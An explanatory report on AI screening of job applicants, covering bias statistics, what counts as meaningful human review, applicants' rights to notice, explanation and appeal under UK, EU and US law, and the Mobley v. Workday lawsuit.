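Adverse impact against Black applicants was found in 10.6% of pymetrics positions, and 7% of positions discriminated against Black-sounding names in the experiment by Kline and his colleagues, but these percentages don't show that the software was less fair than recruiters. The economists compared invented candidates with equivalent qualifications, while pymetrics compared real people who had played the games differently.

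The reply works well against anyone who assumes that a return to human screening would end discrimination. It doesn't answer an applicant who asks the building firm to check its software and fix any problems it finds, because recruiters' prejudice doesn't justify bias in software. It also doesn't address repeated rejection. Discrimination in the 108-company experiment varied widely between employers, so a Black applicant whom one company treated unfairly had a reasonable chance of fair treatment at the next. If all the companies had used the same biased model, the applicant would have had less reason to keep trying.

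Shared software does make a fault easier to correct, because the vendor can fix the model for every client at once, whereas 156 employers would each have to retrain their own recruiters. But someone has to find the fault first, and pymetrics' pooled results gave its clients little reason to look for one.

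## What counts as a human decision

Employers often answer complaints about wrong or unequal rejections by saying that a person makes the final decision, as Hipps said of Sopra Steria's recruitment team. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job seekers valued human involvement about as much as a large cut in wrongful rejections. But a "final decision" by a person can mean that a recruiter reads every CV or that one clicks "confirm" under a list of names.

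Human review means that a person with the power to change the outcome examines an application or the software's assessment of it. Such review is of little use to an applicant unless the reviewer sees the application itself, has time to judge it, and sometimes overrules the software.

The last condition needs care, because a reviewer who rarely overrules accurate software may be doing the job well. In the earlier example, the software rejected 865 of 1,000 applicants, including ten who were suitable. A reviewer who spotted half of these mistakes would overrule the software about five times in 865 rejections. In a random batch of 100 rejections, there is a 55% chance that she would overrule none. An employer that finds no reversals in 100 rejections has learned little, but it should be suspicious if it finds none in several thousand.

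Frequent overruling isn't a good sign in itself either. Zhao and Wei cite a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's results tended to get worse hires.

### The legal line

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Employers owe extra safeguards to anyone on whom such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the ICO counts recruitment without meaningful human involvement as significant. The safeguards don't apply to decision support, in which a person decides with the software's help.

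According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), "meaningful" human involvement means that a person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand how the system works and where it fails, and should consider the information behind the decision. These conditions apply to every decision about every person, and should be met before the employer acts on it. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

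This test is close to the four conditions above. It adds training and leaves out time, although a recruiter with two seconds per CV can hardly consider its contents. It also doesn't require the reviewer to have ever overruled the software.

The ICO treats an automatic rejection as a human decision if a person set a simple rule and the software merely applied it. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. The building firm's knockout question about the right to work is probably such a rule. A person also chose the firm's threshold of 0.70, but the software has to evaluate Maya's CV to produce the score, so an automatic rejection below the threshold is probably an automated decision.

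The guidance is a draft dated 31 March 2026, so details could change. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year. Many employers already mistake automated decisions for decision support. Another law firm, Blake Morgan, notes in *When the computer says no* that the ICO found human involvement especially limited in shortlisting.

### Four hard cases

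Suppose the software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter opens only the top 50. The other 950 get no human review, even though the recruiter could scroll down to them. Employers often assume that they are covered because someone looks at a shortlist at some point, but Browne Jacobson warns that this assumption is frequently wrong. Even if an employer says it rejected the 950 because it had filled the job, the software's scores determined who was in the running when the job was filled.

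If the recruiter had instead opened the first 50 applications to arrive, the other 950 would still have gone unread. No software would have evaluated them, so the rules on automated decisions probably wouldn't apply. The law protects applicants from being judged by software alone, but it doesn't entitle them to have a person read their applications, which is what many of them want.

In the second case, a recruiter approves 865 rejections with one click. She has the authority to overrule any of them, but she hasn't seen the applications. Even if she spent ten minutes on the list first, she would have about 0.7 seconds for each person. Her approval fails the ICO's test, which requires involvement to be active and more than a token gesture. The click would be harmless if she had already read the applications and were only sending the emails.

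A recruiter who reviews only appeals can meet all four conditions for the people who appeal, but nobody reviews the software's decisions about everyone else. The original rejections are still automated in law, because any human review comes after the employer has applied them. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose staff look at a credit decision only if the customer challenges it, and says the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. Reviewing only appeals may also miss most mistakes. If one in 20 of the 865 rejected applicants appealed, and suitable people were no more likely to appeal than others, the recruiter would on average see fewer than one of the ten suitable applicants.

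The hardest case is a recruiter who reads every application carefully but sees the software's score first. She meets the first three conditions, and if she is properly trained, her employer can probably describe the software as decision support. Whether she still makes up her own mind depends on how strongly the score influences her.

### Choosing with a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured this influence in a University of Washington experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The 528 participants were Americans who joined through Prolific and were not professional recruiters. For each of four vacancies, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview.

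Four of the five CVs were about equally good. Two belonged to White men and two to Black, Hispanic or Asian men. Participants could tell the candidates' race from their names and their memberships of student and heritage groups. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any choice that included him. Every remaining choice therefore had two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

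Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three, they saw simulated recommendations: one set was neutral, one moderately biased and one completely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the average racial preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models. The table shows how often the software and the participants favoured White candidates. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

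| Recommendations | Software, well-paid jobs | Participants, well-paid jobs | Software, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favour other men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
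| Only other men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. When the bias was total, they went against it in about one in ten choices for well-paid jobs and one in seven for low-paid jobs.

The 90% figure is easy to misread, because participants who favoured White candidates still had to choose one man from the other group. When the software recommended only White men for well-paid jobs, the figures imply that participants selected 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. With the moderate bias towards White men, the ratio was 0.71. Both ratios are below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Without recommendations, participants selected about 75% of each group.

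The four good candidates in the experiment were so similar that participants could easily follow the software's advice without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore shows that bias can pass through a human reviewer when candidates are close, but not that a reviewer would reject an obviously better candidate on the software's advice. Some participants were also inattentive. The researchers discarded 15% of the original choices because they included the unqualified man, whom the software never recommended. Real recruiters have more at stake, though they may be just as rushed.

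Participants' opinions of the software did little to protect them from its bias. When it recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor still moved about 45 percentage points towards those candidates. Those who said the recommendations weren't important to them moved only about 4 points, on average, when total bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but 49 points when it contradicted them. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are less certain than the main result. People may resist a bias they recognise. In an earlier experiment cited by Wilson and colleagues, with 260 participants and German and Turkish candidates, people relied less on the recommendations once they noticed the bias.

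### What might weaken the software's influence

Before choosing candidates, some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measured how readily they linked race with status. Employers already use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The pattern also concerned which groups participants favoured for well-paid and low-paid jobs, so it isn't evidence that the test made them less likely to follow the software.

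Another common proposal is to explain the AI's recommendations. In the research that Wilson and colleagues review, explanations sometimes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but the benefit depended on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. An explanation can also make a bad score more persuasive.

A simpler precaution would be to hide the score until the recruiter has read the CV and recorded a judgement. Participants who saw no recommendations had no clear racial preference, so this first judgement should at least be free of the software's bias, though Wilson and colleagues didn't test the precaution. A recruiter might still change her mind after seeing the score, but the employer would have a record of how often she did and for which applicants. Zhao and Wei recommend experiments that compare people working alone with people who see a prediction, with or without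 the evidence for it. They also suggest checking whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups than for others.

### Whether reassuring review corrects mistakes

Lingjun Zhou, Jinsong Li and Jie Cao (2026) studied how rejected applicants respond when a manager reviews an AI rejection. According to Zhao and Wei, the manager's review improved applicants' reactions to the organisation in two studies that combined different research methods. The finding gives employers a reason to offer review, but it doesn't show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fairer.

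This result also seems to conflict with Piercy and Baumler's finding, reported by the University of Kansas, that ratings of fairness didn't seem to depend on who decided. The two results may be compatible, because someone can think better of an employer for taking a second look without thinking the decision itself any fairer.

A much larger study of court decisions suggests that people may be reassured too easily. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought algorithms less fair than human judges, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and kept the final say. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing",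 in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Job applicants may react differently from people evaluating court cases. But if they react the same way, an employer could get most of the goodwill from a review that changes no decisions. A manager at the building firm could confirm all 865 rejections without reading a CV, and the applicants might feel better about the firm even though the ten suitable ones were still rejected. So applicants' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether review corrects wrong rejections.

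There is less evidence on whether human review corrects mistakes. Zhao and Wei describe an experiment with 180 runs of an automated hiring process, in which a human checkpoint reduced unsupported claims in CVs but didn't catch every subtle one. An employer could test its own reviewers by mixing in invented applications that are clearly good but have falsely low scores, then counting how many of those scores the reviewers overrule.

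### What real review costs

*UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) describes two ways for employers to comply with the ICO's position. They can accept that their decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, or they can give a person a genuine role in every decision about a candidate. According to the article, the second option is often impractical at high volume, and many employers are likely to choose the first.

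Reading 1,000 applications at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which costs £1,000 at £20 an hour. The firm could save a little by reading only the 865 that the software rejected, or a lot by reading only some of those. The table uses the earlier example, in which a more lenient threshold would have passed 100 more applicants, five of them suitable.

| Rejected applications that a person reads | Hours | Cost | Suitable applicants among them |
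|---|---|---|---|
| All 865 | 43 | £865 | 10 |
| The 100 closest to the threshold | 5 | £100 | 5 |
| A random 100 | 5 | £100 | About 1 |

A firm filling one job can afford £865. The average employer in the Institute of Student Employers' survey received 11,600 applications and would pay about £11,600 to have someone read them all.

A reviewer who reads an application can still misjudge it. Suppose she is right about 90% of suitable applicants and 90% of unsuitable ones, which is far better than the recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's study did. If she read all 865 rejected applications, she would accept nine of the ten suitable people, but also about 86 unsuitable ones. The firm would then have 230 candidates to consider instead of 135.

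Reading the applications closest to the threshold is the way to find wrongly rejected applicants with the least effort, but it misses anyone whose score is far too low, such as an applicant whose degree the software lost when it copied the CV. Zhao and Wei suggest also sending a person any case where required evidence is missing or sources conflict, which would catch some of these errors.

Reviewing a random sample of rejections gets few people reconsidered, but an employer can use it to estimate how often its software's rejections are wrong. Suppose the firm samples 100 rejections from each of ten similar vacancies and finds that 12 of the 1,000 people were suitable. The true rate would probably be between 0.6% and 2.1%, or between 5 and 18 suitable people rejected per vacancy. That range is wide, but most employers have no estimate. To get one, the firm would have to interview or test the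 people its reviewer picked out, because even the 90% accurate reviewer would mark about 110 of the 1,000 as suitable, and only about 11 of those would be.

Reviewing a sample of the rejections also doesn't make the rest human decisions. The ICO says ad hoc spot-checking isn't enough, because some automated decisions will go unchecked. If Maya were among the 865, a random sample of 100 would give her a 12% chance of having a person read her application. The firm would still owe the other 765 people the safeguards for automated decisions.

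However, a large employer may help suitable applicants more if it admits that its rejections are automated, reads the borderline cases and tests a random sample than if it pays someone to approve 865 names. It would have to stop telling applicants that a person made the decision.

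## The right to be told, to get an explanation and to appeal

Applicants who complain that nobody explains AI screening may want any of four things. The first is notice that the employer uses AI to judge them. The second is access to the data the employer holds about them, including their scores. The third is the reasons their applications failed. The fourth is a fresh decision by someone with the power to change the result.

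Suppose the building firm receives the version of Maya's CV that says she "processed wages on the company's system". The software scores it 0.68, below the threshold of 0.70, and rejects her with a two-line email. If the firm never told her that it uses software to screen applications, Maya has no reason to think a score exists, so she doesn't ask to see it.

Suppose the firm tells her about the screening program and gives a reason, "limited knowledge of payroll software", but won't show her the data. She can't tell whether the program misjudged her CV or lost part of it when copying the text from the file. She could tell from the firm's record, which contains the whole CV, a grade of 0.4 for payroll software and a total of 0.68.

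She can't tell from the numbers alone what to do next. If she appealed now, she would probably stress her six years of experience, which the screening software has already graded at 0.9. Once the firm explains that her CV doesn't name any payroll software, she can supply the name. Her grade for that requirement then rises to 0.5 and her total to 0.71, which is enough to pass.

A careful reviewer might have noticed the gap without Maya's help. But when the applicant has to start the process, each step is of little use without the one before. The steps also have to happen quickly. British employers normally have a month to answer a request for personal data, and may have hired someone by then.

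### Britain since February 2026

Maya can ask for her data, including her score, even if a recruiter rather than software rejected her. Her other rights depend on whether the decision was solely automated. If it was, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, requires the employer to give her information about the decision. The article, printed in *Rights of the data subject*, also requires the employer to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

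The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced this article, but similar safeguards existed before. The bigger change is that employers can now justify solely automated decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment report describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The new rules have been in force since 5 February. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they are not retroactive, so someone rejected by software in January has to rely on the old ones.

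The ICO expects employers to inform applicants when they collect the application, when an applicant asks for their data, and when the software makes a decision. Employers should explain how they use the tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. A decision calls for information about the applicant's own result, so a general privacy notice isn't enough at that point, although many employers thought it was. The ICO found no employer that told candidates how accurate its tool was.

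The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes three employers, each with a different failing. The first scored CVs against the job profile but told candidates only that screening "may be automated". The second made decisions from behavioural games and had an online form for requesting a human review, but never pointed candidates to the privacy notice that linked to the form. The third used a chatbot for first interviews and told candidates about their rights in follow-up emails, but had no procedure for handling their requests.

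The most common failure was that employers mistakenly believed a person was making the decisions, so they hadn't put the safeguards in place. An applicant can hardly correct that mistake, because she can't see whether anyone opened her CV. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers it contacted were probably making automated decisions, and all 16 have agreed to act on its recommendations.

The guidance meant to settle such questions is unfinished. The ICO's consultation on its draft closed on 29 May, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). Regulations in force since 12 May also require a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Leiu expected before the end of the year. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and powers, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds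 the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists the guidance and the code as forthcoming.

### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, which makes prohibition the default. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law.

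None fits AI screening well. Someone who needs a job can't easily refuse consent. EU regulators' guidelines from 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting before it can offer a contract, but the building firm has only 400. In Britain, the ICO's *Key findings* says consent and contract are unlikely to be appropriate grounds for using personal data in most recruitment.

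The EU's highest court has interpreted these rights broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on that score. A vendor's match score might therefore qualify even when a recruiter formally rejects the applicant. In 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court confirmed that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result. *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, a Chambers commentary, notes that Britain loosened its rules just as the EU clarified this right.

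The Austrian case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court said that handing over a complex formula wouldn't be an adequate explanation, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. With that kind of explanation, Maya would learn that naming her payroll software would have raised her score from 0.68 to 0.71.

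The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties that apply whether or not anyone is rejected. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and design the software so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to put competent people in charge of that oversight, monitor the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is being used.

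These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. A month later, *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), an article from the EU's employment network, EURES, still gave the August date. It also told jobseekers that no AI tool can make a final hiring decision without a qualified human. That overstates the Act, which requires human oversight of the software but doesn't require a person to decide every application.

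The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a significant decision and of the decision's main elements. This would help applicants whose rejection a recruiter had approved, because the right isn't limited to solely automated decisions. The right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but applies only to high-risk systems, so lawyers could argue over whether applicants can use it before December 2027.

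Regulators may enforce the older data protection rights sooner. On 11 November the EDPB, the board of the EU's national data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027. The action will cover the right not to be subject to such decisions and the related right of access, but national authorities can choose whether to join.

A Spanish decree in force since 5 October requires employers to tell workers in writing how software helps decide matters such as their pay, hours or promotion, according to *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026). Existing staff can request the information and should get it within 30 working days. The decree doesn't give rejected applicants the same right, but Spain's data protection agency has told one company that its screening tool needs risk checks and real human review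 before the company switches it on.

### The United States

No general federal law clearly gives American applicants all of these rights. However, people suing the recruitment-software company Eightfold argue that a law on consumer reports already lets them see and dispute its assessments. Some states and cities have written their own rules.

| Law | Notice | Reasons for a rejection | Decision by a person | Timing |
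|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | No | No | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois | Yes | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Yes | On request | In some cases | Employers must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Yes | Some disclosure, details left to the attorney general | Human review | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and race, but an employer with a bad ratio can keep using the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

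Few employers have published the audit reports and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 calls for. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with embarrassing results has an extra reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, which may help explain why nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8.

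The city has done little to find out who is complying. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, which may be because candidates who never got a notice didn't know they had anything to complain about.

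Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and it prohibits uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. It doesn't require an explanation or an appeal.

California has two sets of rules. Under civil rights regulations in force since October 2025, the state's discrimination law explicitly covers automated hiring systems, and employers must keep the systems' records for four years. Separate rules, which the state's privacy regulator finalised in September 2025, require larger businesses to give applicants notice and, on request, an explanation. These rules apply only where a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Applicants can sometimes opt out or appeal to a person, but an employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works without discriminating unlawfully.

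Colorado replaced its much broader 2024 law before it took effect. The governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026, and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law's focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The law covers technology that employers use to "materially influence" a decision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. This test is wider than Britain's, because a program that ranks applications for a recruiter could meet it even if the recruiter takes a real part in the decision.

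The new law's weakness is enforcement, because applicants can't sue an employer that fails to give them notice or an explanation. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The attorney general must also issue rules by 1 January on what employers have to disclose after an adverse outcome, and the value of the explanation will depend heavily on those rules.

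### Whether disclosure helps

In the experiments described earlier, mentioning AI put off some applicants, including some who would have done well. But those applicants chose to stay away once they knew the facts, and an employer that hides its use of AI to keep them is protecting its own supply of candidates.

A more serious problem is that there may be no consistent reason for the score. In Privacy International's test, both products wrote summaries of how well a candidate fitted the job, and the wording varied between identical CVs. Talenteria's software reported that one legal officer had less than three years of relevant experience, below "the 7-year threshold for a higher score", but still gave 7 out of 10. Privacy International found no explanation in either product of how it turned such judgements into scores. A recruiter using either product could have told a candidate little beyond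 the summary.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the score of Maya's better CV averages 0.71 but typically varies by 0.05. If a run gives 0.68 and she is rejected, the software might again list her limited knowledge of payroll software as the reason. But her knowledge was just as limited on the runs she passed. She failed this one by chance, and an employer is unlikely to tell her so in a rejection email.

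The firm could test a reason before sending it by editing the CV as the reason suggests, scoring both versions repeatedly and comparing the averages. With that much variation, it would need about 22 runs of each version before a difference of 0.03 could be distinguished from chance. Software can do that cheaply. If no difference appeared, the firm would have no good reason to give Maya, and she should get a fresh decision.

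Employers also worry that applicants will use detailed reasons to game the system. The ICO accepts this concern and says employers needn't disclose material that would let candidates do so. Reasons are more harmful when applicants can easily fake what they describe. A hospital can safely tell applicants that a surgeon needs a licence, because it can check. It is riskier for an employer to reveal that expertise in payroll software has a weight of 0.3. An applicant with a total of 0.60 could claim expertise she doesn't have, raise her grade on that criterion from 0.4 to 0.9, and pass with 0.75.

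But Maya would use the same information to describe real experience that the screening tool had missed. The firm could let her do so and ask both applicants about the software at interview. It could also give reasons only after the decision, without publishing its weights, though a company that recruits for the same job every month should expect applicants to share those reasons with each other. Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, and it gives applicants who can pay for good advice an advantage over those who guess.

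The case for notice is simpler, since nobody can contest a decision they don't know about. Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely query or contest the result. This could mean that candidates were satisfied, or equally that they didn't know software was involved, didn't know how to complain or thought complaining was pointless. The ICO says its evidence can't explain it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people often don't know AI is affecting them and that gaps in regulation will leave some without redress.

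Notice of AI screening may still do little for the applicants who need it most. For *Transparency in the datafied workplace* (2026), Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 workers and job applicants in the EU and four other countries. They found that employers' transparency measures were fragmented and procedural, and that ways to opt out were often unclear. They argue that disclosure works worst where one side has much more power than the other, as in hiring. An applicant who has no other job to go to and learns about the software from a privacy policy will probably accept the policy.

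It would be better to put the information in the rejection email, which could give the score, a tested reason and a link for requesting a review. If one in ten of the building firm's 380 rejected applicants used the link, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take the recruiter a little over six hours. At the same rate, the average employer in the Institute of Student Employers' survey might get about 1,100 requests, which would take more than 180 hours. Either employer would also have to keep some interview places open until the reviews were finished, or a successful appeal would come too late.

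## Lawsuits and organised campaigns

An appeal can at best reopen one application. Applicants who think the software itself breaks the law can sue, but few do. Experts say this is because applicants don't know when employers use AI and because suing over new technology is difficult, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

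Money is another obstacle. Suppose Maya could prove that the building firm wrongly rejected her. The firm interviews 20 people for one job, so she lost roughly a 5% chance of being hired. If the job pays £28,000 a year, that chance is worth £1,400 in first-year pay, minus a share of whatever she earns elsewhere. A lawyer could cost more than that before the first hearing. If 45 firms rejected her, she would have a separate small claim against each one.

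A rejected applicant would also struggle to prove discrimination, because adverse impact is a difference between groups and she knows only her own result. The employer and the vendor can each blame the other, since the vendor built the software but the employer made the decision.

Individual applicants occasionally find evidence of discrimination. An applicant to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, was rejected, then sent the same application with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company had set its software to reject women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, while denying wrongdoing. Two applications were revealing because the alleged filter was a fixed rule. If AI screening can score the same CV differently on different runs, a different result might be due to chance.

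### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its recruitment software discriminates by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used the software and been rejected every time. Some rejections came within an hour or outside business hours, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

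A hundred rejections are some evidence, but how strong depends on the chance of getting an interview. If each application had an independent 5% chance of leading to an interview, someone would get none from 100 applications about 0.6% of the time. At a 2% chance, the figure would be 13%. Fast rejections could also come from knockout questions. Judge Rita Lin found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with Mobley's claim that Workday trained its AI on biased data, were enough to let the case continue. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

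No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The main rulings so far concern which claims can proceed, who can join them and what evidence the plaintiffs can see.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Lin dismisses the complaint but lets Mobley rewrite it |
| July 2024 | She allows the adverse-impact claims and dismisses the claims of intentional discrimination |
| May 2025 | She provisionally lets applicants aged 40 and over sue together over age discrimination |
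| July 2025 | She includes applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024 |
| May 2026 | Another judge lets Workday keep its bias tests private |
| June 2026 | Lin allows claims under California law and a further disability claim |

### When a vendor is the employer's agent

US discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday did not employ or refuse to employ Mobley. His lawyers first argued that Workday was an employment agency, but Lin rejected that theory. She accepted, however, that Workday could be liable as the agent of employers that had handed it part of their hiring.

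Her test is how much the software contributes to the decision. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she compared software that only carries out an employer's criteria to a spreadsheet program. If an employer sorted applicants by age in Excel and refused to interview the older ones, Excel's maker would not be liable. Mobley alleges that Workday does more by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

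In the building firm's case, this would probably protect the vendor from a claim about the right-to-work question, because the firm wrote it. A claim about the match score would be stronger, because the vendor's model evaluates the CV. Workday says its AI can't reject anyone without some employer involvement. Lin replied that a vendor can take part in a decision without rejecting people automatically, so passing a "low" score to an employer could be enough.

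The best argument for vendor liability is that the vendor builds the model and can correct it for every client. Suing one vendor is also more practical than suing hundreds of employers. But a vendor may not know whether a client relies on the scores, and the client can change the settings. Holding only the vendor liable would give careless employers less reason to check what they buy. Mobley's theory doesn't require this, since an employer and its agent can both be liable.

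### Who can sue together

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, which people must opt in to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically.

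Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". He only had to make substantial allegations that a common policy affected the applicants, and approval allowed his lawyers to notify others. Lin left open which scores count as a recommendation. One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, grades the fit between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and it isn't obvious whether "good" counts as a recommendation.

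Members don't have to show that they were qualified for the jobs. Lin reasoned that being made to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury, which is enough to ask the court to stop the practice. Anyone who wants damages may have to show more.

She also held that the case could go ahead even if the software's effects differed between employers, because statistics could show its net effect. This helps the plaintiffs sue together but could hurt them at trial. A serious disparity at one employer can disappear when the results are pooled, as in the earlier example of two jobs, so older applicants could have been treated unfairly at some of Workday's clients and still lose a case about all of them.

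### The 1.1 billion rejected applications

Sellers (2026) wrote in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that applicants had been rejected 1.1 billion times "using Workday's software tools", and that the collective could therefore include hundreds of millions of people. He cited a law firm's post, Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), which attributes the figure to Workday. This figure, the best known in the case, is often taken to mean that Workday's AI rejected 1.1 billion applications, but Sellers's wording could also cover rejections made without AI.

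Workday gave the court this estimate to argue that too many people would have to be notified. It covers all applications rejected through the platform in the period, including those from people under 40, those to employers that had switched the AI off, and those that a recruiter read and turned down. The figure is also for applications rather than people, and several plaintiffs say they sent hundreds each. Lin pointed out that the estimate did not apply the limits in the definition of the collective.

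Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in to the lawsuit over Workday's AI screening, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and more than 15,000 did. They may include people the AI never scored, because applicants could opt in without knowing whether it had scored them. The number who joined is much smaller than the number of applications the AI scored poorly, though nobody has published a count of those or of the ones it wrongly rejected.

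### The evidence the plaintiffs can't get

To prove adverse impact, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, how the software scored them and how old they were. Workday had tested its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, which made the results confidential. For this reason, Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction.

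Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, finding that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs had asked customers for the data, but some told them to get it from Workday. She encouraged the two sides to work the problem out. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools to hire.

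Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they don't harm protected groups. A model that uses only qualifications can still pass older applicants at a lower rate, so the first statement doesn't rebut a claim of adverse impact. The second would if the tests were good, but Workday has kept them from the plaintiffs. Companies often keep legal advice confidential, so this isn't evidence that the results were bad.

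### The 2026 rulings and Workday's reply

In January Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over adverse impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts, which cover states including Illinois and Florida, have taken that view. Their decisions don't bind courts in California. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin let the age claims continue and later refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the question, an older applicant's right to sue over biased software may depend on where the case is heard.

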